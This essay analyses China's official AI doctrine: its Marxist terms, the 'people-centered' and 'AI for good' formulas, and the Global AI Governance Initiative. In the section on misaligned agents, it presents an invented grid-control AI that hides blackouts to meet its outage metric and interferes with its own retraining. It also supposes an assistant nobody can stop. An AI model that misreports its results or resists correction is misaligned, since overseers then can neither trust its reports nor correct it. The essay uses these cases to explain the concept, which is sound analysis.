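# Marxist and people-centered official doctrine on AI in China

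## Who writes China's official doctrine on AI, and the Marxist terms it uses

The Chinese Communist Party describes artificial intelligence (AI) in a few fixed phrases. AI should be "people-centered" and develop "for good", and it must stay "secure and controllable". Leaders use these phrases in speeches, and ministries write them into policy. Academics in university schools of Marxism then explain them using concepts Karl Marx developed in the nineteenth century to analyze factories, wages and machines. The phrases and explanations together make up an official doctrine, though no single document sets it out and its parts are not always consistent.

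Parts of the doctrine can differ widely, as two statements on AI risk show. *Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence* (2022), an article by Wang Shuixing in the leading journal *Studies on Marxism*, calls the end of humanity a "counterfactual" risk and predicts that AI will end capitalist wage labor instead. Xinhua's *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Security and Controllability* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and China's president, who told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that measures against loss of control must improve in good time. Xi's statement carries much more weight than Wang's, and the two may not concern the same danger.

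### What each kind of text binds anyone to do

Xi's own words rank highest. He delivers them in speeches and in Politburo study sessions, where the party's top two dozen or so leaders hear a lecture and Xi adds his remarks. Outsiders see only summaries of the study sessions, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists on Chinese technology policy. Xi's speeches take effect through party discipline, which obliges members to carry out the leadership's decisions, and because companies anticipate what officials want, though no court can apply a speech. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes the officials' language at the Shanghai conference as guidance that companies "will interpret and may benefit from aligning with". Kendra Schaefer of the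 consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech there to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what providers may publish.

Documents of the party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below the leader's words. Examples include the State Council's 2017 plan for a new generation of AI and its opinion of 26 August 2025 on "AI Plus", a program for spreading AI through the economy and public services. These documents assign tasks to ministries and local governments, which answer to their superiors for the results. A private company usually has no direct duty under them until a ministry or local government turns a task into a rule, a subsidy or a procurement condition.

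Ministry rules impose legal duties on companies. Xinhua mentions dedicated rules for generative AI and for "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for generated or altered media, along with standards that set ethical limits. Companies must follow mandatory technical standards, while recommended ones are voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them. Xinhua also cites the amended Cybersecurity Law, which brings AI into national legislation on network security. As a statute, it legally outranks any ministry rule, whatever its political rank. Xi can redirect several ministries with one sentence in a speech, but regulators cannot fine a company for breaching that sentence, so the political ranking of these sources is almost the reverse of their legal ranking.

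Commentary in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and from Xinhua, the state news agency, is not binding, but officials can learn from it which phrases are current and how to expand on them. Foreign analysts read it for the same reason. Arcesati, for instance, reads Xi's remarks on human control alongside an essay that the party's top theory journal published the day before, and infers that the leadership may understand "control" broadly, to include preserving human judgment.

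Academic articles have the least authority. They bind no one, not even the author's own university. Wang's dismissal of human extinction was therefore never a position of the Chinese state, unlike Xi's remark, which is one but does not by itself require any laboratory to run tests.

### How a formula spreads

A *tifa*, or official formula, is a wording that the Chinese party leadership adopts and that officials and scholars then repeat. One example is "secure and controllable". At a Politburo study session that *People's Daily* summarized on 1 November 2018, Xi asked for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". In October 2023 he announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, China's statement of principles on the subject, which the foreign ministry published. It turns the three adjectives into nouns and adds fairness, and it also contains "people-centered" and "AI for good". Two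 years later, when a United Nations panel on science and technology asked for contributions on innovation in the age of AI, China (2025) submitted the text of the Initiative.

Xi's July 2026 speech, given on the morning of the 17th, spread faster. The same day, CCTV's *Xi Jinping: Ensure AI Always Remains Under Human Control* (2026) reported the passage on risk, and China Military Online ran an article with the same headline. The overseas edition of *People's Daily* (2026) printed the speech on 18 July. Xinhua published a commentary on 19 July, with a title taken from the second of Xi's four points. By 20 July, Yao Xu, secretary-general of an AI governance center at Fudan University, had appeared in CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), whose title comes from the speech's opening.

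Scholars repeat the official wording too. At a study session in 2018, Xi compared AI to the lead goose that pulls the flock along behind it. The comparison reappears in Wang Shuixing's 2022 article, in Yang Xiujun's *The Formative Logic, Core Meaning and Practical Strategy of Xi Jinping's Important Expositions on AI* (2024), and in Lu and Zhang's *The Value Orientation of Artificial Intelligence Development from the Perspective of Chinese Modernization* (2026), which cites the newspaper summary of that session nine times. Scholars also take phrases from one another. Wang wrote that whether AI affirms or negates the human essence depends on the social system in which it "labors"; Yang uses nearly the same sentence and lists Wang's article among the references.

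Because Chinese writers so often repeat the leadership's wording, word counts are a poor guide to what they believe. If a thousand Chinese articles call for controllable AI, that shows how far the leadership's wording has spread, but little about what the writers fear. Changes in the official wording are more informative, since somebody had to decide on them. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes in the DigiChina collection that leaders used to mention safety last in their remarks on AI, or only perfunctorily, and takes its more prominent place in the 2026 speech as a sign of a real but modest shift.

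### Schools, journals and grants

Schools of Marxism teach the political courses that Chinese undergraduates must take, train graduate students and publish research. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for the social sciences and humanities, has its own Academy of Marxism and publishes journals, including *Studies on Marxism* and the more general *Social Sciences in China*. Professors need publications, and their work fills most of the journals' pages. *Studies on Marxism* files papers under regular headings. One of these, "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", creates a steady demand for articles about the leader's thought, and Yang Xiujun's article appeared under it. Liu Haijun's *The Civilizing Role of AI and the Paradoxes of Its Development* (2021), a reading of Marx's *Capital* and its manuscripts, appeared under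 "Basic Principles of Marxism".

Funding has a similar effect. The National Social Science Fund, the state's main source of grants in these fields, paid for Wang's 2022 article through a project on information civilization "from a Marxist perspective". Lu and Zhang had support from one of the Fund's major projects and from an AI research program at Tongji University's School of Marxism. In an opinion of August 2025, the State Council asked scholars in philosophy and the social sciences to work toward a theoretical system of "AI for good". Lu and Zhang quote that request on their first page as the setting for their inquiry, and the journal *Science and Management* published their paper ten months after the opinion came out. These links don't prove that a funder dictated a conclusion, but they do explain why so many articles answer the questions that the State Council has asked.

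Yang Xiujun's article on Xi's remarks about AI could not have reached the opposite conclusion, which is one sign that Yang is interpreting policy rather than writing as an independent author. The article sorts the remarks into four "views", on strategic opportunity, technological empowerment, ethical norms and people's livelihood, and illustrates each with quotations. It then recommends party leadership as the first means of putting them into practice. Such articles are good evidence of how the party wants people to understand its formulas, but they do little to show that the formulas are true.

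A second group argues from Marx and gives Xi a smaller part, but its conclusions still seem fixed in advance. Wang Shuixing's *Reflections on AI from Marx's Labor Theory of Value* (2021) openly says that admitting AI could fully replace human labor would mean denying Marx's theory of value, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. The paper concludes that AI creates no value. Wang Ke's *The Role of AI in Realizing the "Two Inevitables"* (2021) defends the *Communist Manifesto*'s claim that the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat are equally inevitable, and holds that the arrival of AI cannot falsify it. The steps of these arguments can and deserve to be checked on their merits, but their agreement with the theory is not independent confirmation of it.

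Other scholars reach conclusions that are not found in the party's phrases. In *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa (2019) warned that further progress might produce a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in all intellectual abilities, and that machines could then dominate, enslave or even destroy humans. Han is still optimistic overall, because he expects people to keep raising their own intellectual powers. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuity Thesis of AI*, argues that a superintelligent agent would become a knowing subject in its own right, and rejects the view of AI as a tool that simply keeps improving. Yang's article appeared in *Social Sciences in China*, an officially sponsored journal, so official sponsorship does not keep such arguments out of a journal.

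It is harder to establish how many people believe the official theory. In Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (2026), the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis recalls a professor in a top Chinese economics department admitting that most colleagues "pay only lip service to Marxism". That is one anonymous remark about economists, whose training in China has long relied on Western textbooks. It may not hold for schools of Marxism, which employ their staff to teach and study Marxist theory.

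### The Marxist terms

A single workplace, a translation agency, can illustrate all of the terms that these authors use.

*Productive forces* are everything a society can use to produce things: people, their skills, tools, materials and applied science. At the agency, they include the translators' command of languages and the translation software. *Relations of production* are the arrangements of ownership and control under which people use those forces. The agency's owner also owns the software, and the translators sell their working hours. Marx held that a revolution in productive forces brings about a revolution in relations of production. Much of the Chinese literature on AI relies on this claim. Wang Ke uses it to argue that AI should help overturn capitalist relations altogether. Yuan Wei, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, uses the same two concepts to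 argue that AI's benefits and risks come from its application, which the mode of production ultimately decides. Since 2023 Xi has added his own term, "new quality productive forces", for production driven by advanced technology.

*Living labor* is work that people are doing now, in contrast to past work stored in machines and materials. A translator revising a contract performs living labor. The translator's software stores the earlier labor of programmers and of the translators whose texts were used to train it.

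In Marx, *value* means the labor time that society needs, on average and with current tools, to produce a commodity. If an average translator needs one hour for a standard page, translating it adds one hour of value, even when a slow colleague takes three. Value differs from usefulness, since a page can be vital to a patient and still take an hour, and from price, which moves with supply and demand. Yu Tianyu's *Rethinking Marx's Labor Theory of Value under the Challenge of AI* (2025) quotes the passage of *Capital* behind this idea, where Marx says that abstract human labor, meaning labor considered apart from any particular trade, forms the value of commodities.

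*Surplus value* is the part of the new value that workers create and employers keep. Suppose that a translator works eight hours, and that the wage buys goods which took four hours to produce. The first four hours of the day replace the wage, and Marx called them necessary labor. The other four are surplus labor, and their product belongs to the agency. Marx wrote the value of a commodity as

$$c + v + s,$$

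where *c* is the value that machines and materials pass on, *v* is the value that replaces wages, and *s* is surplus value. The rate of surplus value is *s/v*, in this case 4/4, or 100 percent. If better technology cheapens the goods that workers buy, so that two hours now cover the wage, the same eight-hour day yields six hours of surplus and a rate of 6/2, or 300 percent. Machines enter only through *c*. As Varoufakis puts the orthodox view, they transfer the value that their builders put into them and create none. Liu Haijun draws on the division between necessary and surplus labor to explain why AI under capitalism can multiply wealth while it widens the gap in incomes.

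*Alienation* is the condition in which people's own activity and products confront them as an outside power. The agency's translators have spent years producing good translations. The owner trains a system on those translations, then cuts the rate per page because the system does most of the translating. The translators' own product now determines the terms on which they work, and they have no say over it. Liu describes the general result as people being enslaved by things.

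A *subject* (*zhuti*) is a being that acts from its own purposes, unlike an object or a tool. A translator who softens a sentence to avoid insulting a client acts as a subject, but on the usual Marxist view the software that proposes the sentence does not. In the abstract of *The Role of AI in Eliminating the Difference Between Mental and Manual Labor* (2024), Wang Ke of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, writes that AI will remain a production tool for the foreseeable future. Wang also calls for human subjectivity to correct AI's "willfulness", and puts that word in quotation marks, which suggests some unease about applying it to a tool.

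### Misaligned agents, misuse, accidents and social harm

None of those terms refers to a *misaligned agent*, the danger that much of the international research on AI safety is about. A misaligned agent is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, without anyone misusing it. A second invented case, an AI system that runs a city's power grid, helps distinguish this idea from similar ones that are easily confused with it.

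In a case of misuse, an attacker gains access to the system and orders it to cut power to a hospital. The system obeys, but the harmful aim is the attacker's. In an accident, a broken sensor reports an overload that does not exist, and the system cuts off the hospital. Nobody intended this, and the system was still trying to protect the grid. Social harm can occur without an attacker or a fault. For example, the grid company tells the system to save money by giving poor districts the least reliable supply, and the system does so without error, perhaps within the law.

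Suppose that engineers trained the system to reduce the number of recorded outages, and it learned to do this by hiding blackouts. When the engineers prepare to retrain it, it interferes, because a retrained system would record more outages. No one gave it the aim of deceiving them, and no component has broken. One could still call this an accident of design, and the boundary is not sharp, but in practice the system differs from a faulty sensor because it works against its own replacement.

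In this definition, a system has an "aim" if it steers toward a result and finds another route when someone blocks the first. It need not be conscious or a subject in the full Marxist sense. An author who denies that AI will ever be a subject therefore still needs to address the problem of misaligned agents.

The remedies also differ. Passwords and policing help against an attacker, spare sensors help against a breakdown, and changes in law or ownership help against an unjust grid company. Engineers dealing with a misaligned agent have to change what it pursues or keep the power to stop it. Chinese texts seldom draw the distinction in these terms. Lu and Zhang list data security, algorithmic bias, ethical lapses, lost jobs and social unfairness, most of which are social harms. Wang Shuixing's 2022 article holds that people fear the abuse of AI rather than AI itself, which treats the problem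 as misuse. Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) calls in one sentence for preventing "abuses and malicious use" and for keeping AI "always under human control". The second demand could cover a misaligned agent, but Arcesati, who has followed these formulas for years, finds it unclear whether China's leaders intend that meaning.

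## What "people-centered" AI means

China's fullest official account of people-centered AI is the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a text of about two pages. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas investment and construction program. Many of them are developing countries without large AI companies, and much of the Initiative concerns their access to the technology. The *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued the same day, groups the Initiative's contents under development, security and governance, and presents it as a companion to three other initiatives on global development, security and civilization.

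The English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) opens with three paragraphs on AI's opportunities, its "unpredictable risks" and the need to give development and security equal weight. Eleven proposals follow. In brief, China asks countries to:

1. develop AI in a people-centered way, and use it on problems such as climate change and the loss of biodiversity;
2. respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply with AI, and not use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere there;
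3. develop AI "for good", keep it from terrorists and organized criminals, and be prudent about military uses;
4. recognize every country's equal right to develop AI, share knowledge and open-source technology, and not form exclusive groups or disrupt supply chains;
5. test AI systems, manage them according to their level of risk, and keep them under human control;
6. protect privacy and personal data through laws and rules;
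7. avoid bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender;
8. put ethics first, with guidelines, reviews and clear responsibilities, and protect the legitimate rights of various groups;
9. seek wide participation and consensus, while respecting differences in national policy;
10. develop technology for governing AI, including AI that prevents AI risks;
11. give developing countries more say and more help, and discuss an international AI institution within the United Nations.

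None of the proposals includes a deadline or a penalty. The wording on exclusive groups and supply chains fits American limits on chip exports, though the Initiative names no country.

China then took the text to the United Nations. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023*, Zhang Jun (2023), the country's ambassador there, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document under five agenda items, including sustainable development, cybercrime and the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Initiative never mentions. The UN issued it a week later as document A/78/565. Circulation puts a text in front of all member states but does not require a vote, so the Initiative remained China's own position.

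### The goal and its conditions

The goal of the people-centered proposal is "increasing the wellbeing of humanity", and its premise is "ensuring social security" and "respecting the rights and interests of humanity". Developers are supposed to pursue the goal only while they meet both conditions, so a system that made most people better off would still fail if it endangered society or violated those rights. This is stricter than telling developers to produce as much wellbeing as they can, but the clause has no rule for cases where the two conditions conflict.

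"Social security" in the Initiative is *shehui anquan* in the Chinese text, meaning the safety of society, though English readers may take it to mean pensions and unemployment pay. The Chinese term for the welfare system is *shehui baozhang*. *General Secretary Hu Jintao on the Scientific Outlook on Development* reprints a passage in which Hu, Xi's predecessor, used that term when calling for sounder systems of employment, income distribution and welfare. The two terms are easy to confuse because *baozhang* also appears in the Initiative, as the verb "ensure". The premise therefore includes no promise of support for people who lose their jobs to AI. The safety of society is a broad term that could cover power failures and crime, and probably political unrest.

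The second condition is also easy to misread. In Chinese, the rights and interests belong to *renlei*, humankind, and the usual word for human rights, *renquan*, does not occur in the Initiative. The ministry's English is accurate on this point, but other Chinese translations are looser. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, written with fourteen other Chinese institutions, describes the people-centered approach as one that "respects human rights and interests", which many foreign readers will take as a reference to individual rights. Humankind might have a right to survive, or to share in the benefits of AI, but no single person could easily claim such a right in court.

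Elsewhere the official English omits words, such as "common" from the Chinese goal of humankind's common wellbeing. In the Chinese text, companies supplying AI abroad should accept the jurisdiction of local law as well as obey it, but the English text that Zhang sent to the United Nations omits the duty to accept jurisdiction. The English also opposes any use of AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries, while the Chinese opposes exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology to do so, wording more clearly aimed at the leading AI powers.

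### Two phrases with one translation

"People-centered" in the Initiative translates *yi ren wei ben*, literally "taking the human being as the root". Xi used the same phrase in his Shanghai speech of July 2026, as the Chinese text in *People's Daily* shows. Texts for domestic readers more often use *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, "taking the people as the center". Yang Xiujun places this second phrase directly after party leadership in a list of ways to carry out Xi's ideas on AI. Lu and Zhang make it a keyword of their article, which traces a line from "technology for the people" to AI that benefits the people. Readers of the English term can't tell which phrase a speaker used, for example when China Daily quoted Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of China's planning commission, on the "people-centered" principle in the weeks before the Shanghai conference.

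Li Cunshan, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, traces the older phrase to the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection of political writings, in a passage advising rulers that disorder at the root endangers the state. "Human being" there meant the ruler's subjects, because ancient writers used *ren* (human being) and *min* (common people) interchangeably. In *"Renben" and "Minben"*, Li Cunshan (2005) argues that modern writers should separate the two words. *Ren* contrasts with gods and things, so putting the human being first is a claim about what has worth. When Confucius heard that a stable had burned down, for example, he asked whether anyone was hurt, not about the horses. *Min* contrasts with the state and its rulers, so putting the people first is a claim about whom a government exists to serve.

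Hu Jintao's leadership turned *yi ren wei ben* into a party formula at a Central Committee meeting in 2003. It became the core of his "Scientific Outlook on Development", as Liu Lijuan (2012) recounts in *The Scientific Outlook's "Yi Ren Wei Ben" and China's Traditional Minben Thought*. Hu wanted balanced and sustainable growth, after years in which officials had mainly pursued output. Yang Jinhai (2008), in *Distinguishing "Putting the Human Being First" from "Serving the People"*, describes the change as a move from development centered on things to development centered on human beings. Yang was a senior official at the party bureau that translates the Marxist classics. Some of the views he argued against came from the left, including the claim that *yi ren wei ben* was a bourgeois slogan with no place beside Mao's "serve the people".

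In Mao's slogan, "the people" was a political category whose opposite was "the enemy". Yang defends the humanist phrase *yi ren wei ben* as broader, covering the interests and rights of every member of society as well as matters that reach beyond one nation's people, such as the environment. Yet Hu's 2004 definition, which Yang quotes, is already mostly collective. It starts from the fundamental interests of the masses and ends with all the people enjoying the fruits of development.

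Under Xi, the people became the center of the party's development formula. The 2022 party congress expanded it into three parts: development is for the people, relies on the people, and yields fruits that the people share. Scholars often treat the two phrases as a single tradition. In *Evolution of the Connotation of the People-oriented Thought*, Lü Yaolong and Shi Taiwen (2024) use *yi ren wei ben* for the party's thinking since its founding and treat Xi's "the people above all" as its latest stage. Some scholars also use each phrase with the other's usual audience. In *Analysis on People-centered Scientific and Technological Innovation Concept of Xi Jinping*, Zhou Shi (2025) presents the domestic phrase as a Chinese contribution to global technology ethics. *The Civilizational Narrative of the Governance Logic of "People-Centered" Promoting "AI for Good"* explains *yi ren wei ben* to Chinese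 readers through historical materialism, Marx's theory of history, and starts from the needs of "real and historical humans".

A simple explanation for the difference in wording is that *renmin* ("the people") raises an awkward question in a text addressed to all countries about whose people it refers to. It would be a mistake to infer that there are two doctrines, a humanist one for foreign audiences and a collectivist one for domestic audiences.

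### Humanity, the people and the individual

Suppose a Chinese hospital group trains an AI system on patient records without asking the patients. Diagnoses improve across the country, so the Chinese people benefit as a whole. The government keeps the system from foreign hospitals to preserve a commercial lead, so humanity benefits less than it could have. The records leak, and an employer fires one patient after learning of her illness. Whether this AI is people-centered depends on whether "people" means humanity, the Chinese people as a whole or the individual, and the official phrase can be read in all three ways.

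Humanity includes foreigners and, on most views, future generations. Xu Chun (2004), a philosopher at Peking University, interpreted *yi ren wei ben* as referring to humanity in this sense in *Distinguishing "Putting the Human Being First" from Anthropocentrism*. Xu wanted it to keep older humanist concerns, such as dignity, equal rights and individuality, and to add the survival of humankind as its ultimate concern. Xu was writing about humanity's relation to nature, long before the current debate about AI, but the idea extends easily to any technology that might threaten everyone.

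*Renmin* is a narrower and more political idea. Wang Shikai, in *Bringing the People Back into the Study of Chinese Politics*, describes the Chinese people as a single body formed when the Communist Party joins with the masses. In this view, the party makes the masses into a people through a long political process, and a population without the party would not yet fully be a people. *Evolution Logic and Development Law of the CPC's View on the People* traces the category from an alliance of classes during the revolutionary wars to a more inclusive one in the reform period. It now includes many more citizens, but someone still has to decide who belongs.

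Some authors hold that the levels fit together. In an article on the philosophical meaning of Xi's remarks, for example, Huang Xinquan and Li Jianjun (2020) interpret his *yi renmin wei zhongxin* as both service to the people and the pursuit of happiness for all humanity. These two aims often coincide, since a better flood forecast in China can also save lives in Bangladesh. The hospital group's system shows that they can also diverge, and even when they coincide, an individual such as the fired patient can lose.

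### European and OECD wording

The European Union's AI Act states almost the same goal as China does. *Recital 6 Human-centric technology* (ai-act-law.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the act's articles, describes AI as "a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". Xi used similar language in July 2026, when he called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity".

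The differences are in what accompanies the goal. Article 1 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, joins "human-centric and trustworthy" AI to the protection of health, safety and "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter". The Charter is the EU's bill of rights, and individuals can rely on many of its provisions in court. The Act also bans certain AI practices outright. In *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, Pavlidis argues that rights function in the Act as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers" as well as aspirations. A threshold can stop a system from going into use, and a trigger can start a procedure such as an assessment. Pavlidis expects difficulties in putting this into practice, so the Act's wording doesn't show how well it protects people.

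Comparing a statute with a diplomatic declaration is a little unfair to China, which has binding AI rules of its own. The AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, are a closer match because they are also voluntary. The OECD adopted them in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They list "human-centred values" alongside the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and mention individual dignity and autonomy. The Initiative's clause on AI for good also lists democracy and freedom, but as common values of humanity rather than as rights a person can claim.

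The contrast fades when governments want a statement that everyone will sign. At their 2023 summit in New Delhi, the G20, which includes China, the United States and the EU, promised to "put people at the center" without having to settle which people, as the Shanghai academy's report records. Backer (2024), in *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance*, a commentary that translates the Initiative along with Chinese essays on it, argues that the European, American and Chinese frameworks each reflect and export the political and economic model behind them. The wording fits that argument, since the EU text emphasizes rights and legal procedure while the Initiative emphasizes equality and consultation among states.

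### What the formula settles in three cases

In a hypothetical case, a city installs AI cameras that pick out likely criminals. Crime falls and nine in ten residents approve, but the software keeps flagging the same 2,000 innocent people, so the police repeatedly stop them. The cameras seem to serve both wellbeing and the safety of society. Whether the Initiative protects the 2,000 depends on who they are. If most of them belong to one ethnic minority, because the developers used skewed data, the system breaches the clause against discrimination. If they have nothing in common except facial features that the software misreads, that clause doesn't help them. The privacy clause opposes *illegal* collection of personal information, and the city can make its cameras legal. The ethics clause protects "various groups", but these people are not a group in any ordinary sense.

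Chinese thought could support a firmer answer. Li Cunshan cites Mencius, who held that the sages would not kill one innocent person even to gain the whole empire, and reads this as recognizing the worth of each life. Yang Jinhai's version of *yi ren wei ben* gives rights to every member of society, so the 2,000 would also have a claim that the majority's approval does not cancel. But the Initiative does not give them such a claim, and other governments would have trouble using it against the city. Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in an interview that Backer translates, says each country's AI policies fall within its own sovereign jurisdiction. In Europe, one of the 2,000 could at least invoke a Charter right, although the law permits limits on many of these rights and the person might still lose.

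The formula is harder to apply to a popular AI assistant that nobody can reliably stop. Suppose its developers published the model openly and millions of copies now run on private computers. Users are happy and nobody has come to harm. Judged by user satisfaction, the assistant is a success. Whether it threatens the safety of society depends on whether "safety" means that no harm is occurring or that people could prevent it. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, whose essay Backer also translates, supports the second, stricter reading. Li holds that people-centered AI is inseparable from preventing risk, and that a risk nobody can predict counts as high. Xu Chun's concern for the survival of humankind also supports this reading.

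Another official could reject these interpretations without contradicting the people-centered clause. The assistant fails only because of the separate demand for human control, which makes no exception for popular products. That demand does not specify whether the user, the company or the state must be able to stop the assistant. The demand is also in tension with the Initiative's support for open-source technology, because developers cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

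The formula is clearest on aid to developing countries. Hoarding AI or blocking others from developing it goes against the Initiative, while sharing it is in the Initiative's spirit. In his Shanghai speech, Xi said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, MAZU. China is also to set up AI cooperation centers with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026, for Deutsche Welle) describes this as AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance, and the editors of the DigiChina forum also saw the conference as Beijing's chance to pitch an alternative model. Neither view counts much against the aid, because storm warnings are just as useful to a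 fishing village whatever the donor hoped to gain.

The equality the Initiative calls for is between countries, and it leaves each government to speak for its own population. A storm-warning system would help everyone in the storm's path, but the government receiving the technology might prefer software for tracking its opponents. The supplier would then be respecting that country's sovereignty and laws, as the Initiative requires, while some of the country's people came to harm. The sentence on jurisdiction in the Chinese version would at least let local courts deal with a Chinese supplier, but only if those courts were willing to act.

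### Who decides what the people's interest is

If governments speak for their populations, a critic can argue that the "people-centered" formula never constrains the party in China. On the official account, a policy is people-centered if it serves the people's fundamental interests, and the party always represents those interests. Whatever AI policy the party adopts is therefore people-centered, and nobody could show otherwise. Chinese authors make the second claim themselves. Wang Shikai affirms that the party has always represented the fundamental interests of the broadest masses. Gu Yuping and Zhang Lijun (2020), in an article on keeping one's word as the hallmark of people-centered development, treat Xi's remarks as the unity of the party's character and the people's.

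Li Cunshan found the same gap in the classical tradition. Confucian thinkers believed in government *for* the people, he writes, but had no concept of government *by* the people. He quotes Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese republic, as saying that people who cannot govern cannot enjoy the benefits. Li concluded that the people must elect those in power and keep them in check. He published this in a mainstream Chinese philosophy journal in 2005, when Hu Jintao was China's leader.

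The official reply is that the doctrine should be judged by results. According to *People-centered Development: Its Generation Logic and Scientific Connotation*, the purpose of development is the people's good, its driving force is the people, and its basic value lies in sharing the benefits. Yang Jinhai describes a test for officials, dating back to Mao, of how far the masses see their interests realized and how satisfied they are. Defenders can also point to the constitutional article that assigns all power to the people, which Wang also cites. On this view, a leadership that talked about the people while incomes stagnated and only the rich gained from AI would fail by its own standard.

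This reply is partly convincing, because researchers can measure whether AI diagnosis reaches rural clinics or whether its profits stay in a few coastal cities, and the answers might embarrass the party. But that could happen only if researchers are free to publish bad results and citizens are free to complain, and an appeal to results guarantees neither freedom. "Relying on the people" also falls short of Li's demand, because people can supply labor and ideas for development without having any say in its direction.

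Shared benefit is also a poor guide in some of the cases above. People the cameras keep misidentifying may share fully in their city's growth and still have good reason to complain. The assistant that nobody can stop would do very well on both development and shared benefit until someone needed to stop it.

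## What "AI for good" means and how it is checked in AI models

"AI for good" is the usual English version of *zhineng xiangshan*, a four-character phrase that literally means "intelligence toward the good". Chinese diplomats use it in declarations that contain no measurable targets. Chinese regulators have had to be more precise, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public needs to know what its model may produce. Their standards list 31 risks, call for at least 2,000 test questions and set a pass rate of 90 percent. None of these standards cites the phrase, and they are its practical counterpart only in that the state uses them to decide which models are acceptable.

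### From a company slogan to a diplomatic formula

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, had a very similar slogan, *keji xiangshan* ("technology for good"), before the government adopted its own. It became part of Tencent's mission statement in 2019 as a promise about the company's own products. The government's phrase replaces "technology" with "intelligence". The similarity makes borrowing plausible but doesn't prove it, since *xiangshan* is an ordinary expression that Chinese speakers also use for people who turn toward goodness.

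The *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 made "AI for good" a principle for states. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs links this principle to respect for international law and to "humanity's common values", which it lists as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom.

Xi used a longer version in Shanghai in July 2026, *xiangshang xiangshan, zaofu renlei*. The official English translation is "for the positive, for good and for humanity", but the Chinese is closer to "upward, toward the good, bringing benefit to humankind". "Upward" adds little that anyone could check, though the last part does specify who should benefit. In the Chinese sentence, the development of AI around the world should move in this direction, so the phrase still describes what people do with a technology.

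The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, runs a program whose English name is also AI for Good. It holds summits and promotes useful applications of AI, such as those in health care. China's formula is broader because it also covers crime, military research and the values that AI should reflect. A country can take part in the UN program without accepting anything in China's Initiative, and a Chinese official who praises "AI for good" may not be referring to the UN program.

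### What "good" describes

Suppose a company sells software that copies voices. A hospital uses it to give patients back the voices they lost to throat cancer, and a fraudster uses it to imitate a daughter asking her father for money. If "good" describes the user's purpose, the hospital's use is good, the fraudster's is bad, and the software is neither. If it describes effects, unintended results also count, such as people no longer trusting phone calls from their relatives. If it describes how the software itself tends to behave, it matters whether the software refuses to imitate the daughter, and whether it would still refuse when nobody was checking.

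The Initiative's clause on AI for good is mostly about the purposes people use AI for. It warns against terrorists and criminals, and it calls for military prudence but leaves armed forces free to use AI. Its sentence on common values concerns "AI development", which people carry out. The clause does not describe AI systems with bad tendencies of their own, although the Initiative's separate demand for human control could apply to them.

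Commentary in the state press judges AI by its effects as well as its purposes. In a 2023 China Daily opinion piece on the Initiative, a Beijing commentator calls AI a double-edged sword that could make humanity worse off "if wrongly deployed", which places the source of harm in deployment. The same writer also wants humanity to be able to press a stop button before a disaster gets out of control, and concern about misuse alone doesn't fully explain that. People's Daily's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026) illustrates the newer wording with AI clinics in Saudi Arabia and self-driving technology in Singapore's logistics industry, which are examples of benefits and wider access to them. In this sense, a clinic is good if its patients get better care, regardless of what goals its software has learned.

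Marxist scholarship on the formula gives developers even less to test. *The Civilizational Narrative*, which explains people-centered AI through historical materialism, starts from AI's power both to enable people and to replace them, and traces this power through the past, present and possible future of technology. Its abstract describes the article as a reflection on civilization more than a practical response to AI.

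One line in Xi's 2026 speech comes closer to addressing the software's own dispositions: "We must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values." In the Initiative, the common values guide the people who develop AI, whereas this line, read literally, treats AI systems as having values themselves. That is odd in a speech that also calls AI a "trusted tool".

The context suggests a narrower meaning. Xi spoke the line while discussing mutual learning between civilizations, right after warning that AI should not erode the world's cultural diversity. The "values of AI" are probably the outlook expressed in a model's answers. A model trained mostly on English text might present American family customs as normal and Chinese ones as exotic. Xi discussed human control in a different part of the speech and did not connect the two subjects. Engineers who study what AI systems pursue could still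 cite the line in a grant application, since it doesn't exclude their work, but the speech gives little reason to think Xi meant it that way. The line also raises a difficulty, because one set of values for all AI can protect each culture's uniqueness only where the cultures agree on what words like "freedom" require.

### The standards that developers have to meet

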